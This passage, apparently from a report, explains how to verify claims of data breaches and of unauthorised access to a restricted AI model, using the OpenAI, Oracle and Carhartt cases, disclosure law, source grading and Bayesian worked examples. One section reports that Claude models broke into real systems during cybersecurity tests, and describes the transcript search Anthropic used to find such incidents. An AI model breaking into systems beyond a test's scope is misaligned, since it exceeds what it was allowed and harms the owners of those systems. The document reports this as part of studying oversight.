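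In *No, OpenAI Wasn’t Breached* (10 February 2025), the security company KELA reported that all 30 credentials in a sample shared by emirking were in its own collection of data stolen by infostealers. These are malicious programs that copy passwords from infected computers. The credentials came from 14 different sources, and the infections dated from October 2023 to July 2024. Emirking's only other post had also offered infostealer data.

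OpenAI said it had "not seen any evidence" that the offer was connected to a compromise of its systems "to date", according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Finds No Evidence of Breach*. KELA's findings fit that statement well, because a thief who had copied one company's database would probably not have passwords that were already circulating in 14 separate collections.

The evidence was incomplete. Even if emirking had picked the 30 credentials at random, up to about 9.5% of the full set, or 1.9 million accounts, could plausibly have come from somewhere else. Emirking chose the sample, which probably helps OpenAI's case, because a seller with data from inside OpenAI would have had good reason to include some of it. KELA sells monitoring for stolen passwords, so it benefits from warnings about infostealers. Its headline was also firmer than its conclusion, which was that most of the credentials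 on offer did not come from a breach of OpenAI.

The accounts could have been at risk despite OpenAI's statement. KELA found that 23 of the 28 email addresses in the sample had been used to register for other services, which suggests that they belonged to real people. A buyer could have used any password that still worked to log in to an account without breaking into OpenAI's systems.

Oracle gave a much firmer denial the following month. A hacker called "rose87168" had offered data said to be about more than 140,000 Oracle Cloud customers, after trying to get $20 million from the company. Oracle replied that there had been "no breach of Oracle Cloud" and that none of its cloud customers had lost data.

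According to SecurityWeek's *Oracle Confirms Cloud Hack*, the hacker then provided evidence that included 10,000 customer records, a link to a file demonstrating access to Oracle's systems, and a long video that appeared to show an internal Oracle meeting. Several security companies thought the records looked genuine. Some Oracle Cloud customers told SecurityWeek that their own data was in the leak. Their statements are especially good evidence because they could check the leaked data against their own records and had no obvious reason to help the hacker.

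Oracle staff began privately admitting part of the claim to customers. They told some that an attacker had entered a "legacy environment", according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Singh (2025) in *Oracle tells clients of second recent hack, log-in data stolen*. Oracle said the stolen credentials posed little risk because nobody had used the system for eight years. But according to the same report, some of the credentials dated from 2024, which is hard to reconcile with a system idle since 2017.

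The security researcher Kevin Beaumont attributed the public denial to Oracle's product names. Oracle had renamed its older cloud services "Oracle Classic", so it could say that "Oracle Cloud" was untouched even if an attacker had entered a cloud service that Oracle ran. Techzine reported that Oracle had not clarified whether the affected servers belonged to Oracle Classic, so Beaumont's explanation is an inference. It would account for both what Oracle denied and what it admitted.

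| | OpenAI, February 2025 | Oracle, March–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | More than 20 million account credentials for sale | Data on more than 140,000 cloud customers for sale |
| Claimant's evidence | 30 credentials | 10,000 records, a file link, credentials and a video |
| Company's public reply | No evidence so far of a link to a compromise of its systems | No breach of Oracle Cloud, and no customer data lost |
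| Outside checks | KELA traced all 30 credentials to infostealers | Customers recognised their own data |
| What followed | The post disappeared from the forum | Oracle told customers about a breach of an older system |

OpenAI's cautious denial held up and Oracle's categorical one did not, but two cases are too few to establish a rule, and a company that is certain of its facts should be able to say so plainly. Outside evidence is a better guide than the wording of a denial. OpenAI's denial was believable largely because KELA had found another source for the passwords, while no comparable finding explained how the hacker had obtained Oracle customers' data.

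### Why a company might deny a true claim, or ignore a false one

A quick denial can stop customers from panicking and reporters from repeating the claim. It may also protect the company's position in a legal dispute. In April, Anthropic was suing the US Department of Defense for blacklisting it as a supply-chain risk. According to The Next Web, part of Anthropic's case was that it applied rigorous safety and access controls to its most capable models. Admitting that a handful of hobbyists had used Mythos would have weakened that argument.

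A false denial can do more harm than the original incident. Customers who believe it may leave stolen passwords unchanged, and they have reason to distrust the company's next statement. It can also lead to a lawsuit. The University of Hong Kong's *Oracle quietly admits data breach, days after lawsuit accused it of cover-up* (2025) records one that accused Oracle of failing to acknowledge the breach. Lawyers who foresee such a case will often recommend wording narrow enough to remain true whatever the investigation finds.

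Companies also have legitimate reasons for saying little. Confirming that stolen data is genuine raises its price and encourages further extortion. The person who demanded $20 million from Oracle would have had more leverage if the company had confirmed the records were genuine. A developer may also be unable to explain how it disproved a claim without revealing how its detection works. OpenAI avoided this problem in 2025 because KELA could test the sample without OpenAI's records.

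Some companies refuse to comment on any claim of this kind, true or false. This frustrates reporters, but if a developer promptly denied every false claim, people would soon treat its silence as confirmation.

Customers can take precautions before the company establishes what happened. On 16 April 2025, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), said the scope and impact of the Oracle incident were unconfirmed, but still advised organisations to reset the passwords of affected users and look for credentials written into their software. Changing a password takes little effort compared with the damage a stolen one could do. An organisation with approved access to Mythos could likewise replace its API keys after a credible claim involving one of its contractors, whatever Anthropic had said.

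### What the law requires companies to disclose

A developer that has confirmed unauthorised use of a restricted model often has no duty to tell the public. Data-breach laws mainly protect personal information, and someone who sends Mythos a few prompts through a borrowed account may not have seen any.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the Act counts unauthorised access as such an incident only if it involves the model's weights and results in death or bodily injury. The April users sent requests to Mythos and are not known to have accessed its weights, so their access alone would not have triggered the duty to report.

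The Act also forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A developer that knowingly denied a theft of dangerous weights might therefore break the law. The rule is less likely to cover a vague answer about a contractor's account.

New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

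The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators without undue delay. It defines serious incidents by their consequences, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure, so unauthorised use that caused no known harm would probably not count. Under the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act, providers should send a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights.

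These reports go to officials, who don't have to publish them, so outsiders can't take the lack of a public report as a sign that nothing happened. Federal law has not fixed this. The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026) reported in August that a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models had not moved forward.

### A denial that others can check

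On 2 September 2026, US congressman Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic about cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The letter was not about people gaining access to Claude, but its questions are useful. Casar (2026) asked which dates, models and kinds of test Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs had covered, and whether the company could now say that the three incidents it had disclosed were the only ones. He also objected that outsiders could not evaluate the company's assurances about its safeguards while it withheld the logs.

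A week later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, from January. The company said its original search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while preparing material for METR, the outside evaluator. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

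This is much more informative than "we have no evidence of other incidents". Readers can see how far Anthropic looked and how an earlier search had failed. The wider search also found the four known incidents again, which gives readers some reason to think it would have found similar ones. They still have to trust Anthropic's figures, and the search could have missed an incident that looks different from those four.

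A developer could answer a claim about a restricted model in the same way, with a statement that covers the following points:

1. It states exactly which claim it is denying, including the model, the dates, and whether the claim concerns use of the model, internal systems or weights.
2. It defines terms such as "our systems", and says whether they include vendors, cloud hosts and the platforms that contractors use.
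3. It gives the period and the share of requests that staff searched, and says which records they no longer had.
4. It reports whether the search could find known examples, such as test requests that staff had sent for the purpose.
5. It offers another explanation for the claimant's evidence if there is one, such as an old leak or passwords from infected computers.
6. It names any outsider who checked the work and says what that person could see.

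In the April case, Anthropic could have published a statement like this invented one: "Three people without approval used Mythos Preview through one contractor's account between 7 and 24 April. They also used two other models, both already released. We have searched every request from that contractor but have not finished checking our other vendors." Anthropic would then have confirmed some parts of the claim, denied another and said what it did not yet know, without revealing how it had found the account.

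The developer should also date the statement and correct it when the facts change. Anthropic promised to do so in its July post about the test incidents, which it said reflected its "current understanding".

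## Grading and combining the evidence on one claim

Someone checking a claim often has conflicting evidence, such as a screenshot, an impressive answer and a carefully worded denial. People who verify stolen data, edit newspapers or assess intelligence reports have dealt with this problem for years, and some of their methods work for claims about AI models.

### How Troy Hunt checks a data breach

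The security researcher Troy Hunt runs Have I Been Pwned, a free service that tells people whether their email address appears in stolen data. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* lists five questions the service usually asks about a new breach. The table gives a suggested equivalent for each.

| Question about a breach | Equivalent for a restricted model |
|---|---|
| Has the company acknowledged it? | Which parts of the claim has the developer conceded? |
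| Does the data appear elsewhere online? | Do the files match an earlier leak, or the quoted prices match the developer's website? |
| Does the data have the expected structure? | Do the weights have a plausible size and shape? |
| Have the attackers shown how they got in? | Can the claimant describe a route that a vendor could check? |
| Have the attackers made true or false claims before? | The same question, though few claimants will have a record |

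Comparing leaked data with older data can quickly expose a false claim. In January 2025, Hunt's *You Can't Trust Hackers, and Other Data Breach Verification Tales* described a seller who "guaranteed" the authenticity of data on more than 12 million customers of the Australian retailer JB Hi-Fi. Every email address in a sample of a few thousand had already appeared in a 2023 breach of the bookseller Dymocks. In a genuine new breach, Hunt would expect to have seen only 40–80% of the addresses before. This check also works on leaked code and weights, but a live session with a model may contain nothing to compare.

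Hunt also emails people whose details are in the data. It is easy to say yes to "Is this yours?", so it is better if they supply a detail he can look up. In *If I Can Verify Data Breaches, so Can Those Who Are Breached*, Hunt (2016) recalled a Filipino voter who gave him part of a passport number, which matched the leaked record. An approved user could run a similar check on a claimed Mythos session by sending the claimant's question to the real model without having seen the claimant's answer.

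In the same article, Hunt argued that a company holding all the original records should be able to verify a breach within three hours. That deadline is too strict for an AI developer, which may have deleted the text of a request or left it with a cloud host.

Data can be real without having come from the source the seller names. In January 2017, Hunt's *A data breach investigation blow-by-blow* examined nearly 1.4 million email addresses said to come from a dating site called Eroticy. Several people recognised their old passwords or usernames, but none of the replies he published connected those details to Eroticy. The site didn't answer his questions, so he labelled the breach "unverified". Similarly, a reporter who watches a claimant's model solve a hard problem learns that the model is capable, but it may not be the one the claimant named.

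A month later, in *Introducing "fabricated" data breaches to Have I been pwned*, Hunt added a lower grade for data that very probably did not come from the alleged site. He acknowledged that the grades were his own judgement and that even a "verified" breach was not always 100% certain. Checkers could use similar grades for claims about AI models, provided they graded each part of a claim separately.

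### What a good record can establish

In August 2026, ShinyHunters, the hacking group whose name had appeared on the supposed Anthropic dashboards, released data from the clothing company Carhartt. In *A Cautionary Tale About Data Breach Claims, Verification and Carhartt*, Hunt (2026) initially counted 24.9 million email addresses, but 12.9 million remained after he removed duplicates and addresses that belonged to nobody. In some files, about as many customers were listed as born in Lesotho as in the United States. Hunt concluded that Carhartt had probably stored computer-generated test data beside its real customer records, and that the hackers had copied both.

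The group's record supported that explanation. Hunt had reviewed nearly 100 of its releases and found no data that the group had invented. But even with no fabrications in 100 releases, the group's fabrication rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%. The record also did not show how many customers were affected, so Hunt had to work that out from the data.

A claimant's track record is useful only if the checker knows who is making the claim. Hunt reviewed releases on the group's own site, so his findings are little help in judging dashboards posted elsewhere by someone using its name. The record may also be unproven. The security company Group-IB describes a seller, CoreInjection, who offered vague screenshots as proof of access to a large cybersecurity company. Some researchers believed the screenshots because of the seller's earlier successes, but those also lacked supporting evidence.

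### What newsrooms add

Guidance for journalists places more emphasis on motive. Stanford News' *Journalists must understand provenance, motivation when reporting disinformation, Stanford researchers urge* (2020) introduces Janine Zacharia and Andrew Grotto's guide to reporting on hacked material and disinformation. Motherboard's *How to Report on a Hack Without Becoming a Puppet* suggests asking what the source wants, what effect publication would have, and whether publishing matters more than the harm it might cause. For example, someone selling access to Mythos wants customers, and an article about the offer could attract them.

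The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *How to Responsibly Report on Hacks and Disinformation* recommends that news organisations adopt standards in advance and apply them through a repeatable process. This would also help with claims about AI models, because an editor who has already decided what counts as an adequate demonstration is less likely to accept a poor one when a rival is about to publish.

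The guide assumes that false or hacked information will often be newsworthy and that the main question is how to report it. These assumptions are reasonable for a politician's stolen emails but less so for an anonymous offer of model access, which may be only an advertisement.

### Rating the source and the information separately

Intelligence analysts grade the source with a letter and the information with a number. Dragos's *STANAG 2511* reproduces NATO's 2003 definitions.

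| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

Analysts are supposed to choose the letter and the number independently. A source nobody has used before gets an F, which means unknown rather than bad. A stranger offering Mythos might start at F6. If the developer then found the test request in its records, the rating would become F1, because the information would be confirmed even though the seller's general reliability was still unknown.

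A rating of 1 requires certainty that the confirmation came from a different source. The many articles that repeated Bloomberg's April report could not justify a 1. Anthropic's later statement that it had revoked the access could justify one, but only for the claim that unauthorised people had used Mythos, because Anthropic did not address the report's other details.

The numbers from 3 to 5 depend partly on how well a report fits the known behaviour of an intelligence target. That comparison works better for an army unit that analysts have watched for years than for a new kind of claim about AI. People also tend to choose a letter and number of the same rank, such as B2 or C3, which suggests that their opinion of the source affects their rating of the information.

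The ratings are not probabilities. According to the software company dogesec, a widely used programming library converts a rating of 1 into a confidence value of 90 and a rating of 5 into 10. These values are convenient for sorting reports, but a 90 doesn't mean that 90% of reports rated 1 have proved true.

### One invented offer

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine evidence as probabilities. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

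odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The evidence makes the claim more likely if the ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1.

Suppose a stranger offers to sell access to a restricted model, and a researcher wants to know whether a buyer's requests would reach it. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

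1. The researcher starts from a base rate of 1 in 20, meaning that one in every 20 similar offers is genuine. The odds are 1:19, or 5%.
2. The seller sends a screenshot. If 60% of genuine sellers and 50% of fraudsters would send one as good, the likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 50 = 1.2. The odds become 1.2:19, or about 6%.
3. The seller's model correctly answers a hard new problem during a live session. If 80% of genuine sellers and 20% of fraudsters would pass this test, the ratio is 4. The odds become 4.8:19, or about 20%.
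4. The researcher sends a challenge prompt through the seller, and the developer searches its records for it. If the developer finds it under the restricted model's name, the ratio is 500, and the probability rises to about 99%. If the developer finds nothing, the ratio is 0.1, and the probability falls to about 2.5%.

The live answer counts for less than many people would expect because, although fraudsters are less likely to pass, there are far more of them. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 offers are genuine and 950 are false. After the screenshot, 30 genuine and 475 false offers remain. After the live problem, 24 genuine and 95 false offers remain, so about 20% of the sellers who passed both tests are honest.

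If a new public model can solve the same problem, the ratio of 4 falls to 1, and the probability before the developer's search is only about 6%. A fingerprint test would add almost no evidence if the seller might be passing off Fable 5.2 as Mythos 5.2.

The ratio of 500 leaves some room for a mistake in the search. The ratio of 0.1 requires more trust in the developer, because it assumes that the developer can search 90% of the model's requests and will honestly report what it finds. If there were a one-in-four chance that the developer would hide a match, the ratio would be 0.325, and a failed search would leave the probability at 7.6% instead of 2.5%.

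### Evidence that shares a source

Multiplying likelihood ratios works only if the ratio for each item is calculated assuming the checker already knows the earlier items. If the second item is just a copy of the first, it is equally probable whether the claim is true or false, so its ratio is 1.

Suppose a news report has a likelihood ratio of 4 and two other outlets repeat it without doing any checks. Multiplying 4 × 4 × 4 would raise the claim's probability from 5% to 77%. The correct combined ratio is still 4, which raises it to 17%.

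The same thing happens with lists of breaches. Hunt (2016), in *Data breach claims are often poorly researched, unsubstantiated and ultimately fake*, investigated data said to come from dfb.de, a German football site. Two lists and a social media post mentioned the supposed breach, but the people he contacted did not recall having an account there. Hunt concluded that the data had not come from the site. The lists had probably repeated the same false claim.

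Shared sources are harder to notice in a live test. Suppose the seller in the invented example solves five hard problems instead of one. Suppose also that 80% of genuine sellers and 20% of fraudsters have a model that solves every problem of that sort, while the others can solve none. All five answers would then depend on whether the seller had such a model, so together they would have a ratio of only 4, and the probability would still be 20%, the same as after one problem. Multiplying by 4 five times, as if the answers were independent, would wrongly raise it to over 98%. The researcher would learn more from a different kind of test, such as the developer's search.

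Even the screenshot and the live answer may not be independent evidence. A fraudster who has built a convincing page for the live session can easily take a screenshot of it. If every seller who could pass the live test, fraudulent or genuine, could also produce the screenshot, the screenshot would add nothing. The researcher should then leave it out, which lowers the estimate from 20% to 17%.

The base rate can also cause double counting. A checker who starts from ShinyHunters' own record of genuine releases should not raise the estimate again for the group's good reputation, because that reputation rests on the same record.

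### The missing base rate

Nobody has measured how often offers of restricted models are genuine. Group-IB rates several kinds of criminal data seller as having "close to zero" credibility, but these are analysts' judgements, mostly about stolen databases, and the company gives no count of true and false offers. It also sells investigations of such sellers, so it has a commercial interest in emphasising fraud. Hunt's review of nearly 100 releases comes closer to a measurement, but it covers one successful group that had already published its data.

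Measuring how often these claims are genuine would require a list of claims recorded when people first made them, before anyone knew which would attract attention. The result could still be very uncertain, because many cases would stay unresolved. Sellers, buyers and developers all have reasons to keep quiet. If three of 100 claims had proved genuine after a year, 47 had proved false and 50 remained unresolved, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 53%.

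Different kinds of claim also need separate rates, because sightings of a model's name are often accurate, while claims to hold its weights are probably much less so. A careless count could also include the same case twice. For example, Group-IB mentions a seller called LordAbe who passed off a bookshop's data as an electronics retailer's, which is probably the case Hunt described.

Because the base rate is unknown, the table shows the results of combining the same evidence as before with several possible base rates.

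| Starting probability | After the screenshot and live answer | If the developer finds the prompt | If the developer finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6% | 96% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 20 | 20% | 99% | 2.5% |
| 1 in 2 | 83% | More than 99.9% | 32% |

People who disagree about the base rate can therefore look at the same demonstration and reach estimates as far apart as 5% and 83%. Arguing about the demonstration won't narrow that gap much, but a match in the developer's records would, because all three starting points then lead to at least 96%. Starting at 1 in 2 would be far too high for an anonymous advertisement, but might be reasonable for a contractor who asks for no money and is known to work with the developer's models.

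### How sure one needs to be

The probability needed before acting depends on what a mistake would cost. It makes sense to act when the probability is higher than:

cost of acting on a false claim ÷ (cost of acting on a false claim + loss from ignoring a true one)

Suppose suspending a customer's account for a day would cost $5,000 in lost work, and leaving a real intruder in place would cause $100,000 of damage. Suspension is then justified if the probability of an intruder is above 5,000 ÷ 105,000, or about 4.8%. If the probability is 20%, the developer's security team should suspend the account while it investigates. If a good search then lowers the probability to 2.5%, the team should restore the account.

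The 20% is only the chance that the offer is genuine, and the team also has to know which account is behind it. If a genuine seller must be using one of four equally suspicious accounts, each account has only a 5% chance of being responsible. Suspending all four would still be just worthwhile at these costs. Permanently revoking an organisation's access does more harm if the team is wrong, so the team should wait for stronger evidence and hear the organisation's explanation first.

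Warning partners in private can be even less disruptive, because they can replace an API key with little effort. At a 20% probability that the claim is true, four out of five such warnings would be false alarms, and partners who receive too many will start to ignore them. The sender should therefore state how sure they are. CISA's *AIS Scoring Framework Used for Indicator Enrichment*, part of a US government scheme for sharing cyber threat information, provides one score for the publisher's confidence and a separate rating for whether other sources support the information.

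In *Introducing unverified breaches to Have I been pwned*, Hunt made a similar distinction between warning people and accusing a company. He was dealing with data allegedly from the dating site Badoo, which denied being the source. Some people in the data confirmed having accounts, while others were adamant that they had never joined. Hunt told the people affected that their details were circulating, but thought it would be irresponsible to declare that Badoo had been hacked.

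A newspaper should not state a claim as fact when it has only a 20% chance of being true. It also cannot undo a mistake as easily as a security team can restore an account. Other outlets may repeat the story without its qualifications, as happened with Semafor's report about China, and many readers will never see a correction. If printing a false claim as fact did 20 times as much harm as holding back a true one, the formula would require a probability above 95%.

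Attributing the claim to the seller reduces the harm but does not remove it, because phrases such as "The attacker claims…" still give fraudsters publicity, as Group-IB argues. This is a good reason not to report an anonymous offer that has only a 20% chance of being genuine, especially if the article would help the seller find customers. It is a weaker objection to a story like Bloomberg's, whose source was not known to be selling anything. If the request matched one in the developer's records, a newspaper could report as fact that it had reached the model, and explain how it knew.

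Accusing a named person or company requires more evidence, because several things have to be true at once. Suppose the developer's match makes it 99% likely that the request reached the restricted model. Suppose also that the records point to an employee's account, and there is an 80% chance that the employee was using it, rather than someone with a stolen password. If it was the employee, there is a 70% chance that they knew the access was being sold. The probability that the employee knowingly took part is then 0.99 × 0.80 × 0.70, or about 55%. That is enough to suspend the account and question the employee, but far from enough to publish their name.
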